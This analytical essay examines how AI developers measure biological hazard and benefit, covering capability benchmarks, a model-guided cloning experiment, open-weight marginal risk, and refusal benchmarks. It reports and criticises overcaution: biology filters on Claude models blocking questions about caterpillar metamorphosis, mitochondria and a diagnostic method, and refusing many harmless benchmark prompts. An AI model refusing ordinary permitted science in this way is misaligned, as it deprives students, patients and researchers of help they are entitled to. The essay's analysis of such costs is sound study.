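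In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on the publicly described exams, but by June 2025 they scored clearly above the experts and often close to full marks. Most of the exams were then saturated, meaning that they could no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. The main exception was SecureBio's set of virology troubleshooting questions, on which Claude Opus 5 has since scored far above the experts.

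Ho and Berg consider a low score on these exams good evidence that a model adds little risk, but they call a high score "highly ambiguous". The exams are therefore good evidence about hazard only when models fail them, and models now usually pass. Anthropic gave much the same reason when it rewrote its policy in 2026.

The exams are ambiguous partly because they leave out much of the work. One tests whether a model can find errors in published protocols, but a real attacker could avoid those errors by looking up the correct version. Another often resembles a science quiz. Sceptics of the risk also argue that making a weapon takes practical skill and a well-equipped laboratory, and an exam tests neither. Ho and Berg think physical trials would help but could still mislead. A trial may overstate the danger if the researchers provide a laboratory that an attacker would struggle to obtain, as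 Hong and colleagues did. It may understate the danger if the participants have less time and determination than a real attacker, which was probably true of the Boston undergraduates as well.

Even a clear numerical threshold can be hard to interpret. In its trial of weapons planning for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave a baseline of 25% for people with only the internet, and treated fivefold uplift as the mark of significant additional risk. But

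5 × 25% = 125%,

so no model could reach the mark if 100% was the maximum score. Ho and Berg point out that the threshold could make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic had not stated the range. They accept that developers have to keep some details secret for safety, but doubt that this explains such omissions.

They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But they thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards, because the tests could not rule out the danger either. This is a reasonable way to treat a possible catastrophe, but it means developers publish and act on hazard figures without knowing how closely the figures track the danger. If developers applied the same standard to benefit, they could hardly object that the available figures were too uncertain to publish.

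The research organisation FutureHouse created LAB-Bench, a family of exams, to find out whether AI systems could be useful assistants in biology research, not to measure dangerous abilities. Developers nevertheless use parts of it in their hazard sections.

### Tests of useful biology

Newer tests resemble scientific work more closely. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, describes the test that OpenAI uses in the beneficial capability section of its GPT-Rosalind cards. The test has 750 tasks written by 173 scientists, all with doctorates and industry experience. A task may include images, gene sequences or raw data, and may require the model, for example, to analyse a tumour sample and recommend treatments. The scientists also wrote 19,020 marking criteria, about 25 per task. An automated grader applies them, and human experts check a sample of its marks.

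A model passes a task if it earns at least 70% of the points. GPT-Rosalind, the best of the five models in the study, passed 36.1% of the tasks, and all five failed the same 171 tasks. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the tasks that relied on text alone, but only 28.1% of those that involved files or web links, which are common in real research. On 109 tasks, it earned at least half the points on average but passed less than a fifth of the time. A plan whose only error is one reagent might earn most of the points and still fail in the laboratory.

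LifeSciBench measures benign capability. A separate group of 453 experts reviewed its tasks and nearly always agreed that they were realistic. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe the scores as evidence of ability at individual tasks, not "a direct estimate of downstream research impact", and suggest comparing them with studies in working laboratories. Their description of the scores is more careful than OpenAI's in the system card.

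Marking open-ended answers always requires some judgement about what makes an answer good. OpenAI tried to avoid this in GeneBench-Pro, a test of data analysis in genetics and related fields, by simulating each dataset. The test's creators therefore know the correct answer and can check that reasonable methods reach it and tempting mistakes don't. *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the 129 problems at its highest reasoning level, and 31.5% in a mode that uses more computing power. When OpenAI began work on the first version, its best model solved fewer than 5%. OpenAI expects that models may saturate the new version by the end of 2026, so benefit tests can go out of date as quickly as hazard tests.

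OpenAI also tried to put a price on the work. Reviewers estimated that an expert would need 20 to 40 hours for a typical problem, which at $200 an hour costs $4,000 to $8,000, while the model costs only several dollars. OpenAI infers that even partial automation could have meaningful economic and scientific value. That depends on how long it takes to check the answers, since more than two thirds of them are wrong. Suppose a problem takes an expert 30 hours, and the expert has to start again whenever the model is wrong. Then

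average time saved per problem = 31.5% × 30 hours − checking time = about 9.5 hours − checking time.

The model saves the expert seven and a half hours per problem if checking an answer takes two hours, but wastes half an hour if checking takes ten. GeneBench-Pro measures benign capability (the 31.5%). The realised benefit also depends on the checking time, which a laboratory could easily record.

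Anthropic used real data for its own test, BioMysteryBench, but asked only about facts already established in another way. A question might give the model measurements of gene activity and ask which organ the cells came from. Anthropic gave each of the 99 questions to up to five experts. At least one expert solved each of 76 questions, and none solved the other 23. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* reports that Claude Mythos Preview correctly answered 82.6% of the questions experts had solved and 29.6% of the rest, and adds that a larger or different panel might have solved more.

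BioMysteryBench, too, measures benign capability rather than benefit. The test's creators must already know the answers, so even a perfect score would add nothing to biology. The models' success on problems that defeated a panel of experts is impressive, but they were often lucky. Anthropic gave every model five attempts at each question. Of the questions from the first set that Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 86% in at least four attempts. Of the questions it solved that had defeated the experts, it solved 44% in at least four attempts and another 44% only once or twice. A scientist who asks once can't easily tell a lucky answer from a reliable one.

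### The cloning experiment

OpenAI came closer to measuring realised benefit in December 2025, in an experiment with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio. The aim was to improve molecular cloning, a routine procedure in which scientists join pieces of DNA and put them into bacteria, which copy them. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard protocol, scientists carried them out and reported the results, and the model used the best results to propose the next batch. Apart from answering clarifying questions, people gave the model no guidance. *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that the final protocol produced 79 times as many correct clones from the same amount of DNA.

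The gain came from two changes. GPT-5 proposed adding two proteins to the step that joins the DNA, and this increased the yield 2.6 times. The other change, which concentrated the bacteria before the scientists added the DNA, increased it 36 times. Together they should have produced

2.6 × 36 = about 94 times the yield

if the gains multiplied fully, and the measured figure was 79. So most of the improvement came from the simpler change. Other researchers had already reported a similar idea, although OpenAI says its version is new and works with bacteria that laboratories can buy ready-made. The two-protein method is scientifically more interesting, but OpenAI doesn't expect it to replace the standard method for most purposes.

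The screening stage shows why a developer should repeat an experiment before announcing a figure. The scientists tested 44 versions of the joining step over five rounds, measuring each version once. When they retested the eight best, many had smaller effects than before, as one would expect if some had ranked highly by chance. OpenAI therefore based the final figures on three independent repeats. Three is a small number, but an effect as large as 79-fold is unlikely to be due to chance.

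This result is more than a benign capability score, because the clones exist and other laboratories can try the protocol, but it still falls short of realised benefit. OpenAI compared the new protocol with the old one, when the relevant comparison is between GPT-5 and a biologist with the same budget for experiments. A biologist allowed to test 44 versions of one step and 13 of the other might also have found an improvement, perhaps the same one. A higher yield also doesn't always help. A student who needs one clone gains little from getting 79, whereas a team that needs a large library of different clones might save weeks.

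OpenAI could have measured both by giving half of the experiments to biologists without AI and later asking other laboratories whether they had adopted the protocol. The company also ran the experiment to inform its assessment of biological risk, so the same figure of 79 counts as progress in one document and as a possible warning in another.

### The difficulty that remains

Measuring hazard also requires a comparison group and a long wait for results. It may take ten years to learn whether a drug works, but ten years without an attack wouldn't show how large the risk had been.

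Benefit is harder to total than hazard. Developers can concentrate on a few threat scenarios and ask whether a model comes close to enabling any of them, but scientists use models for thousands of different purposes, and a large benefit in one field reveals little about the benefit in others. An accurate total would need a representative sample of users and a common unit of value. Hazard thresholds largely avoid the need for a common unit because they specify one severe outcome, such as the 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's law. A narrow benefit figure, such as hours saved per successful cloning experiment, could avoid it too, since it doesn't require putting a value on human life.

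The burden of proof also differs, because a developer may reasonably add safeguards against a danger it has not demonstrated but shouldn't claim a cure without evidence that it works. This is a good reason to publish benefit figures with wide intervals and modest wording, and to publish no figure for lives saved. It doesn't justify leaving out the time scientists save on common laboratory tasks, which a trial no larger than the one in Boston might well detect.

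## The objection from scientists and open-model advocates

Biologists have a practical reason to want someone to measure the time AI saves them, because developers rely partly on hazard figures to decide how much biological work their filters block. Some biologists argue that developers who weigh only the danger come to see ordinary biology as dangerous and make their filters too broad. Advocates of open models want developers to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. They argue that a hazard score means little unless it is compared with what people can already do without the model and with the good that open models do. Both groups often direct their complaints at Anthropic.

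### Ordinary biology behind a filter

In early July 2026, users of Claude Fable 5 posted screenshots of questions that had triggered its biology filters. According to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026), one user asked how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly and another asked about mitochondria. Derya Unutmaz, a medical doctor, asked for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research, and complained that the model was "as useless as before". Such screenshots are poor evidence of how often the filters misfire, because people share the most absurd cases. However, Anthropic itself described the filters as "intentionally broad right now" in the notice on one flagged answer.

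bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes something closer to an experiment. The blog's author, a researcher, and the molecular biologist Josh Quick put one question to two Claude models and four open-weight models. Quick asked for a report on a chemical treatment that removes human DNA from a patient's sample, which makes it easier to identify whatever is infecting the patient. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, and Quick gave it 75%. The open-weight models Kimi K3, at its highest effort setting, and DeepSeek V4 Pro each got 85%. DeepSeek's answer took three and a half minutes and cost five cents, about twice as much as the refusal.

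In the test, a newer Claude model, Opus 5.5, refused a medical question that its predecessor could answer. According to the notice that came with the refusal, Opus 5.5 had stronger safeguards because it was more capable. The scientists object that a diagnostic laboratory loses an answer it used to get because the developer judges the improved model more dangerous. One question can't show which model is better at biology, especially if the person grading the answers also wrote the question.

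An anonymous biologist took the argument further in June in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post on the newsletter cremieux.xyz. The US government had just restricted foreign access to Fable 5, and Anthropic had taken the model down. The biologist accuses the company of making strong public claims about biological risk with poor public evidence that its models are competent in biology. The biologist argues that such claims invite governments to regulate, and that if every future model had to have Fable 5's original filters, people could not ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework. The biologist also predicts that harsh rules would delay new therapies but, at least in the post's opening argument, doesn't estimate by how much.

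Anthropic used useful work as evidence of danger for its June 2026 system card, as it did in a later exercise on bacteriophages. It paired six biologists with people skilled at using language models and asked each pair to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. With Mythos 5, two of the three non-specialist teams did better than all the specialist teams. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic calls the exercise "beneficial", and also its strongest single piece of evidence that the model might be close to CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons.

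It is reasonable to infer that a model can help attack crops from its ability to help protect them, because a model that can stand in for a specialist in one can perhaps stand in for a specialist in the other, and protection is safer to test. But Anthropic doesn't estimate how much restricting the model hinders plant science.

### What the filters cost

The June card contains the best public evidence on this cost. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, like their later versions, are one model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 when no filter triggers. When one does, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and performance falls to roughly that model's level. So

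safeguard cost = number of legitimate requests blocked × average loss in value per blocked request.

The card's life sciences section has scores for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 but none for Fable 5. Because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, a biologist who used it in June would probably have got results close to Opus 4.8's.

| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Difference in points |
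|---|---|---|---|
| Data-analysis questions that human experts had solved | 83.9% | 80.4% | 3.5 |
| Data-analysis questions that they had not solved | 46.1% | 40.0% | 6.1 |
| Gene activity in single cells | 59.3% | 58.2% | 1.1 |
| Gene activity across a slice of tissue | 69.2% | 66.6% | 2.6 |
| Function of a molecule from its structure | 87.2% | 79.0% | 8.2 |
| Effect of mutations on proteins | 44.8% | 39.6% | 5.2 |
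| Organic chemistry | 90.1% | 86.2% | 3.9 |
| Finding and fixing errors in laboratory protocols | 66.7% | 59.6% | 7.1 |
| Questions about patents | 79.8% | 68.8% | 11.0 |

The differences are modest. In protocol troubleshooting, the student whose DNA-copying reaction failed would lose a correct answer about once in every 14 questions. But this is the loss in Anthropic's apps, where Opus 4.8 takes over automatically. Software developers who connect their own programs to the model get no replacement by default, only an error with a reason for the refusal. For a laboratory that had built Fable 5 into its own software and not set up a substitute,

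loss per 100 blocked questions = 66.7 − 0 = about 67 correct answers,

compared with about 7 in the app. The cost of the same filter can therefore vary almost tenfold with how a laboratory connects to the model.

The gap between the two models also limits how much safety the filter adds. If Opus 4.8 is nearly as good at biology, sending it a question barely hinders either an honest scientist or an attacker. A larger gap increases both the safety benefit and the harm to research, so critics who point to large losses are also giving some evidence that the filter matters. On a hazard test of virology questions, the gap was 9 points (0.56 against 0.47), similar to the larger gaps in the table. Short questions may understate both the safety benefit and the harm to research, because better models seem to have the largest advantage on long projects such as the crop exercise.

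For computer work, Anthropic measured the cost directly. On a set of tasks in a command-line environment, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5's filters interrupted 20.9% of the attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished them. If those attempts had been typical, Fable 5 should have scored about

79.1% × 88.0 + 20.9% × 82.7 = 86.9%.

Its actual score was lower. The filters may have interrupted harder tasks, or switching models partway through may have hurt performance, but a difference this small could also be due to chance. Anthropic could run the same comparison on the biology tests, since it already has two of the three scores.

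In August, Anthropic retrained the biology filter and reported about 85% fewer fallbacks to a weaker model. This mostly helped people with everyday questions, such as patients trying to understand a lab result, students, and doctors with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Patients and students probably ask far more questions than virologists do, so a developer can remove most of the fallbacks without removing most of the harm to research.

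Anthropic defends the broad filters by saying they let it release Fable 5 to everyone else weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a precise filter, which is itself an argument from benefit. It also argues that harmless and harmful biology can look alike. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. The captopril example also supports the critics, because a filter that blocks questions about toxins might block research that would lead to similar drugs.

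### Refusing less of biology

SecureBio agrees with the scientists that some filters are too broad. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) explains why it uses three tiers of prompts. The biomedical literature contains tens of millions of articles, and only a tiny fraction concerns matters such as obtaining dangerous pathogens or engineering one that could cause a pandemic. A developer that defines this fraction carefully can refuse to discuss it and leave nearly everything else open.

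Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the prompts. The two restricted tiers contain 398 dangerous prompts, and the open tier contains 144 harmless ones, including basic questions about risky subjects. Marshall and colleagues gave each prompt to 52 models ten times and had three other models judge whether each reply contained what the user asked for.

The models differed far more in how often they refused dangerous prompts than in how often they answered harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts, while DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, refusing about 34 of the 144. The only models that refused over 90% of the dangerous prompts were Claude models, and none of them answered over 90% of the harmless ones. Claude models were also more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions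 as well as practical ones, which fits the complaints from people who only wanted to learn something.

Marshall and colleagues partly defend the strict models. The harmless prompts that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 refused were mostly close to the boundary with dangerous topics. The benchmark deliberately includes many such prompts, so a model's score on the harmless set exaggerates how often it would refuse an average biologist. They also found that a model can become stricter about dangerous prompts with little effect on harmless ones. Between two tests a few weeks apart, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5% of the dangerous prompts to 73.5%, while its answers to harmless ones barely changed. This is encouraging, but 73.5% is still well below Claude's rate, and gaining the last 20 points may require refusing many more harmless prompts.

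BioTIER also leaves out the people who may lose the most from refusals. If a virologist with an ordinary account asks about a general method for engineering viruses and the model refuses, the benchmark counts the refusal as correct. That is sensible if the virologist can get verified access elsewhere. Otherwise, the benchmark gives credit for a refusal that hinders legitimate research.

Access programmes are the developers' main answer to this problem. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several Claude models, including Mythos, with more permissive biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company has also worked with the US government on an access programme for biology. These programmes could solve much of the problem for large institutions. Students, small companies and laboratories in poor countries may find it harder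 to prove that their work is legitimate, and a scientist with one quick question may not bother to apply.

Other biosecurity researchers agree with the scientists about the benefits of biological research but still support hazard tests. Tom Inglesby's group at Johns Hopkins University argued in 2024 that biological research is, on balance, immensely beneficial, and that AI evaluations should concentrate on the few abilities that could lead to harm on the scale of a pandemic. This responds to the charge that hazard testing treats all biology as suspect, because a narrow test should lead to a narrow filter. Fable 5 launched with much broader filters, so the scientists' complaint is stronger against how Anthropic used its hazard scores than against hazard testing itself.

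### Marginal risk and the case for openness

Open-model advocates object first to who controls the technology. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, objected when Anthropic restricted Fable 5's help with developing AI, at first without telling users when it did so. Fortune (2026) reports that he called the company "anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety". After Anthropic replaced the hidden limits with a visible switch to a weaker model, Lambert argued in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that it is a mistake to expect a few leading laboratories to mediate all major scientific innovation, because science advances when many independent people test each other's ideas. He was writing about AI research, but the argument applies equally to a biologist who needs a company's permission to ask about a virus.

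Open weights also have more specific benefits for biology. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone. A laboratory can adapt it to an unusual organism, and can keep the same version for years so that others can repeat an analysis. Keeping the same version matters because companies change the models they host. In BioTIER, Marshall and colleagues tested four models twice, and the refusal rates of all but Claude Opus 4.8 changed by 12 to 28 percentage points within weeks.

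The advocates' best-known framework for risk comes from Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argue that the right measure is marginal risk, and propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Specify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
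4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack is 10 in a million when people have the internet, textbooks and company-hosted models, and would be 11 in a million after a developer released a model's weights. Then

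marginal risk = 11 − 10 = 1 in a million.

On this view, a report that gives only the 11, the risk with the model, makes the model look responsible for danger that mostly existed without it. A report that gives only an exam score is even less informative, because it estimates neither the risk with the model nor the risk without it. When Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied the framework to existing studies in 2024, they found too little evidence to estimate the marginal risk of open models, in biology or elsewhere.

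The six steps don't include an estimate of benefit. The paper discusses the benefits of openness separately, without quantifying them, and lists more innovation, faster science, greater transparency and less concentration of power among them. Someone who follows the steps could learn that a release adds 1 in a million to the risk and still not know whether its benefits outweigh that increase.

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered both the marginal risks and the marginal benefits of open weights in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It found the evidence insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds and be ready to act. The NTIA didn't quantify the benefits, but it treated them as part of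 the decision.

### The evidence in 2024 and since

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues examined whether the evidence justified the attention biological risk was getting. Several of them worked at Cohere and one at Mistral, competing AI companies that both publish model weights and so had some interest in the answer. The other contributors included Kapoor, Bommasani and other academics.

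They examined two ways AI might increase the risk. The first was that chatbots could help people find information and plan an attack. An early experiment suggested that they could, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. When the research organisation RAND added one, with 45 participants, the groups with a chatbot did not produce significantly better plans. OpenAI found no statistically significant uplift in a 100-person test of GPT-4. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 without giving enough detail for outsiders to judge it.

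The second was that specialised tools for designing proteins and predicting their structures could help someone create a more dangerous agent. Peppin and colleagues found that these tools often worked poorly outside simulations, even for designing drugs. In both cases, they stressed that an attacker needs much more than information, and cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

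Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. They recommended that researchers study the whole chain from idea to harm, concentrate on AI built for biology, and use better-controlled experiments. None of these recommendations concerns benefit. They thought that measuring the hazard properly would show it to be smaller.

Models have improved a great deal since then, and developers' judgements have changed with them. In the June 2026 card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It expected the model to speed up expert teams working on novel weapons and materially increase their chances of success. In August, it added that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". This is a claim about marginal risk, the measure that open-model advocates had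 asked for. If it is right, they can no longer argue that everything is already on the internet.

Anthropic has not published enough for outsiders to check it, though. In the trial of catastrophic biological scenarios for the June card, all five teams included an expert user of language models, and Anthropic describes no comparison team without the model. Non-expert teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic's chemistry trial had a comparison group of three people. A reviewer applying the 2024 standards would still find fault with both trials.

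In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices did real laboratory work, which is closer to what Peppin and colleagues wanted. AI had no visible effect on how many of them finished the core tasks. This result is compatible with Anthropic's newer concern, because the trial tested beginners with models from 2025, whereas the concern is about experts with models from 2026. The claim that AI adds nothing to what the internet offers has become harder to defend, but it still appears true that a good plan is far from a working weapon.

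### Copies that nobody can recall

In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the government's export-control order, and restored access to Fable 5 for some users a few weeks later. A developer that has published a model's weights can't do this, because people keep the copies they have downloaded. It also can't tighten the filters later, as somebody evidently did for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or see what anyone is doing with the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge both problems and list them among the distinctive properties of open models. Because the downloaded copies are permanent, a laboratory can repeat an old analysis, but the developer can't correct a mistaken release.

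How much evidence a developer should want before releasing a model depends on whether the release can be reversed. If the evidence about a company-hosted model is unclear, the company can release it, watch how people use it and withdraw it if necessary. Open weights cannot be withdrawn, so a benefit that would justify a hosted release might not justify an open one. Open-model advocates can reply that waiting also has drawbacks, and that a model that was dangerous when new may be less so once defences have improved.

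BioTIER contains evidence for both sides of this dispute. The best open-weight model refused 47.1% of the dangerous prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. An attacker whom Claude turned away could ask DeepSeek instead. This supports the advocates' claim that one company's strict filter prevents little, and gives biologists a reason to resent the burden it puts on them.

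Marshall and colleagues draw the opposite lesson, that all developers should refuse the same narrow set of requests. They scored only whether a model supplied what the user asked for, not whether the answer was accurate or useful. If the open model's answers are worse, Claude's filter still keeps better ones from an attacker. Open-weight models remain behind the best company-hosted ones but are catching up, so the filter will provide less protection over time unless open-model developers add protections too. A shared standard would be hard to enforce on open-weight models, because users who download one can remove its tendency to refuse.

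Marginal risk also has a weakness when many developers use it. Start again from a yearly risk of 10 in a million, and suppose that ten releases in turn each add 1 in a million. Every developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little to what others have already made possible, but

total risk after ten releases = 10 + (10 × 1) = 20 in a million,

twice the original figure. The baseline rises with each release, so the comparison never reveals the total. Anthropic's practice of assessing absolute risk as well as marginal risk deals with this better than the 2024 framework does. The same logic applies to benefits, since ten models that each save scientists a little time may together save them a lot.

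### What the critics want measured

Few of these critics ask developers to measure benefit. Lambert wants access and fewer restrictions. Peppin and colleagues want better public evidence for claims of hazard, as does the anonymous biologist. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues want that evidence compared with a baseline. All of them value the benefits highly, but they would probably be satisfied if developers measured hazard better and then relaxed their restrictions. Among the works discussed here, the NTIA's report comes closest to requiring that benefits count in the decision itself.

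The practising biologists and SecureBio want something in between, a measure of what filters take away from legitimate users. bede.im compared the quality, price and speed of the models' answers, which is a small measure of usefulness, and Marshall and colleagues publish how often each model answers harmless questions. A developer could estimate the loss without knowing what AI is worth to medicine as a whole, by counting the research requests its filters block and comparing the answers scientists get with those they would get without the filters.

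Such a figure would not settle the dispute over open weights. A company can reduce the burden of its safeguards to almost nothing by verifying its customers well, and open-model advocates would still object that scientists have to ask its permission.

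## Proposals to report benefit alongside risk

One proposal would add a single line to a report's biology section, giving the number of research requests the model blocked. Others would add a second set of test scores, trials with working scientists, or a rough estimate of what a model's knowledge of biology is worth. The more ambitious proposals come closer to measuring realised benefit, but they cost more and give developers more room to exaggerate.

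### A report card on costs and benefits

An independent researcher has proposed a public website that would grade language models on biology, starting with ChatGPT and Claude. Each model would get two scores. The first would measure technical skill in useful biology that somebody could misuse, ignoring safeguards. The second would measure how well the safeguards work on topics with few civilian uses. The site would also give order-of-magnitude estimates of the harms and benefits of each dual-use skill, so that policymakers could compare them.

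The researcher gives the example of two closely related bacteria. One causes anthrax, which was used in attacks in the United States in 2001 that killed five people, made seventeen others ill and led to tens of billions of dollars of biodefence spending. The other, Bt, is a common pesticide, and genetically modified crops that produce its proteins were worth $160 billion worldwide by 2011. Because the two are so similar, a rule that withheld knowledge of anthrax would also hinder work on pesticides.

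Neither figure measures what a language model adds. Farmers would have grown something on the same land without Bt, and no language model helped to develop those crops. A card would need an estimate of the difference the model made. Suppose a model brought forward by three months a new crop worth an extra $1 billion a year. Then

benefit = $1 billion × 3/12 = $250 million.

The three-month figure would be a guess, so a model card that reflected this uncertainty might give a range from $25 million to $2.5 billion. That range could show that the benefit is not negligible, but it would be too wide to be useful for comparing two models.

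The test scores would take much less work to produce than the estimates. The researcher suggests that people write about 100 example questions, a language model expand them into 1,000 to 10,000, and people check the answers. At five minutes an answer, the checking would take about 80 to 830 hours. Most questions would be about harmless organisms, so that a leak would not reveal anything dangerous. But the researcher concedes that even a harmless question in a biosecurity test can reveal which skills matter to an attacker.

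### Pairs of tests

Reporting paired scores doesn't require anyone to put a value on benefit or risk. A developer, or anyone else with access to the model, runs one set of legitimate tasks and one set of weapons-relevant tasks and reports the results together. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card already reports similar pairs for capability, and several groups outside the large developers have begun to do so for refusals.

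*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) contains 61 routine analyses adapted from published research and 46 fictional requests that conceal a hazard. One routine task is a request for molecules that would bind to a snake toxin, similar to work researchers do when they develop antivenoms. One fictional request is for help producing a protein, with no mention that it is toxic, so the model has to work this out from an attached file. The group tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, three times on every task. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

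A developer that published only its refusal rate on hazardous requests could present a high rate as caution. An even higher refusal rate on ordinary research suggests that a filter is reacting to alarming words. Most of the refusals in the test came from separate filters that blocked the request before the model could reason about it. GPT-5.5's filter, for instance, blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. The gap between the refusal rates on routine and hazardous requests is partly a product of the test, because the experts who wrote it kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous requests, while many of the routine ones contained them.

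Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, control the wording more tightly. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts. Within each set the protein-design task stays the same and only the target protein changes, from a harmless human protein to one from a more dangerous organism or a toxin. On identical prompts, the 19 models they tested refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the time. To summarise how well a model tells the prompts apart, they use Youden's J, an index that subtracts false alarms from correct detections:

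J = share of high-risk prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused.

Models that refuse everything or nothing score 0 on J. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the high-risk prompts. Refusal rates alone would therefore rank the models badly. J also misses some behaviour, since half of the 18 leading models tended to hedge on high-risk prompts and then help anyway.

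The two benchmarks also differ on which requests a model should refuse. Wintermute and colleagues treat a request for molecules that bind to a snake toxin as legitimate research. Weidener and colleagues put proteins labelled as toxins in their riskiest group, even when the task is to design something that binds to them. Refusing such a request would count against a model on the first test and in its favour on the second. If one developer reported the first test and a competitor reported the second, a reader could not tell whose filter was better.

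Developers' choice of tests makes comparison harder still. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a common layer for presenting results that already exist, with signals such as whether two scores are comparable. Its monitoring tool, according to *Evaluation Cards*, covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. Even if every result were for a different pairing of model and benchmark,

share of possible pairings with a result = 101,843 ÷ (5,816 × 635) = about 2.8%.

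Better presentation can't fill the other 97%. For biology, an outside body would probably have to choose one set of paired tasks and run it on every major model. Wintermute and colleagues partly address the disagreement over labels by tagging each task with its biosafety level, type of organism and kind of risk, so readers can decide for themselves which refusals they want. They argue that no single refusal profile is correct, because a public chatbot and a service for verified scientists should behave differently. Both research groups work for companies in biotechnology or scientific AI, which may have an interest in fewer refusals.

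Paired scores could also help an attacker choose a model by showing which one combines high skill with few refusals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) addresses a similar problem by dividing the results of biological safety tests into three levels of disclosure. Developers would publish their methods, main findings and benchmark results, share full threat models and detailed analysis only with trusted networks, and keep specific weaknesses private. *ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends designing tasks that measure dual-use skill while revealing as little hazardous information as possible. These measures protect the details of a test, but an attacker can still learn from the scores alone. A developer could publish broad bands for the most sensitive combinations and give the exact figures to a government institute.

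### The share of research that filters block

Developers could report how their safeguards affect legitimate users more easily than almost any other figure, because they already have the records. A biology section could include the number of legitimate requests that filters blocked in the past six months, the fields they came from, and whether a weaker model answered instead. Developers would first have to decide which blocked requests were legitimate, which is difficult.

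Reviewers could read a random sample. With 400 blocked requests, the estimated share of legitimate ones would usually be within five percentage points of the true value, and at five minutes each the reading would take about 33 hours. Suppose that users send a million biology requests, the filters block 20,000, and the sample suggests that 90% of the blocked requests were legitimate. If practically all the unblocked requests were legitimate too, then

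share of legitimate requests blocked = 18,000 ÷ (980,000 + 18,000) = 1.8%.

The section should print both the 90% and the 1.8%, along with the totals, because both percentages describe the same filter and a critic would quote the first while the developer would quote the second. It should also report each field separately, because an average of 1.8% could hide that the filters block most of virology.

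The main objection is that people with bad intentions can fool reviewers by disguising their requests as ordinary research. The published figure would then overstate how much legitimate work the filters block. Reviewers would also read scientists' unpublished ideas, and the dispute over Anthropic's enzyme announcement has made that more sensitive. A fixed set of test prompts avoids both problems, but it can't show what real users lose. A developer could publish both kinds of figure so that readers can see whether they agree.

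Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, adds that a report should identify whose filter did the blocking. A hospital that buys access to a model may add its own filter, but it can't undo the provider's refusals. In one of Mahato's tests, the provider refused 33.1% of legitimate biology questions to Claude Opus 4.8 and none to Gemini 3.5. If the hospital's own filter stopped another tenth of what got through,

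total blocked = 33.1% + 10% × 66.9% = 39.8%.

Mahato set a limit that a system should interfere with no more than 20% of legitimate questions. With Opus 4.8, the hospital could not have met that limit by changing its own filter.

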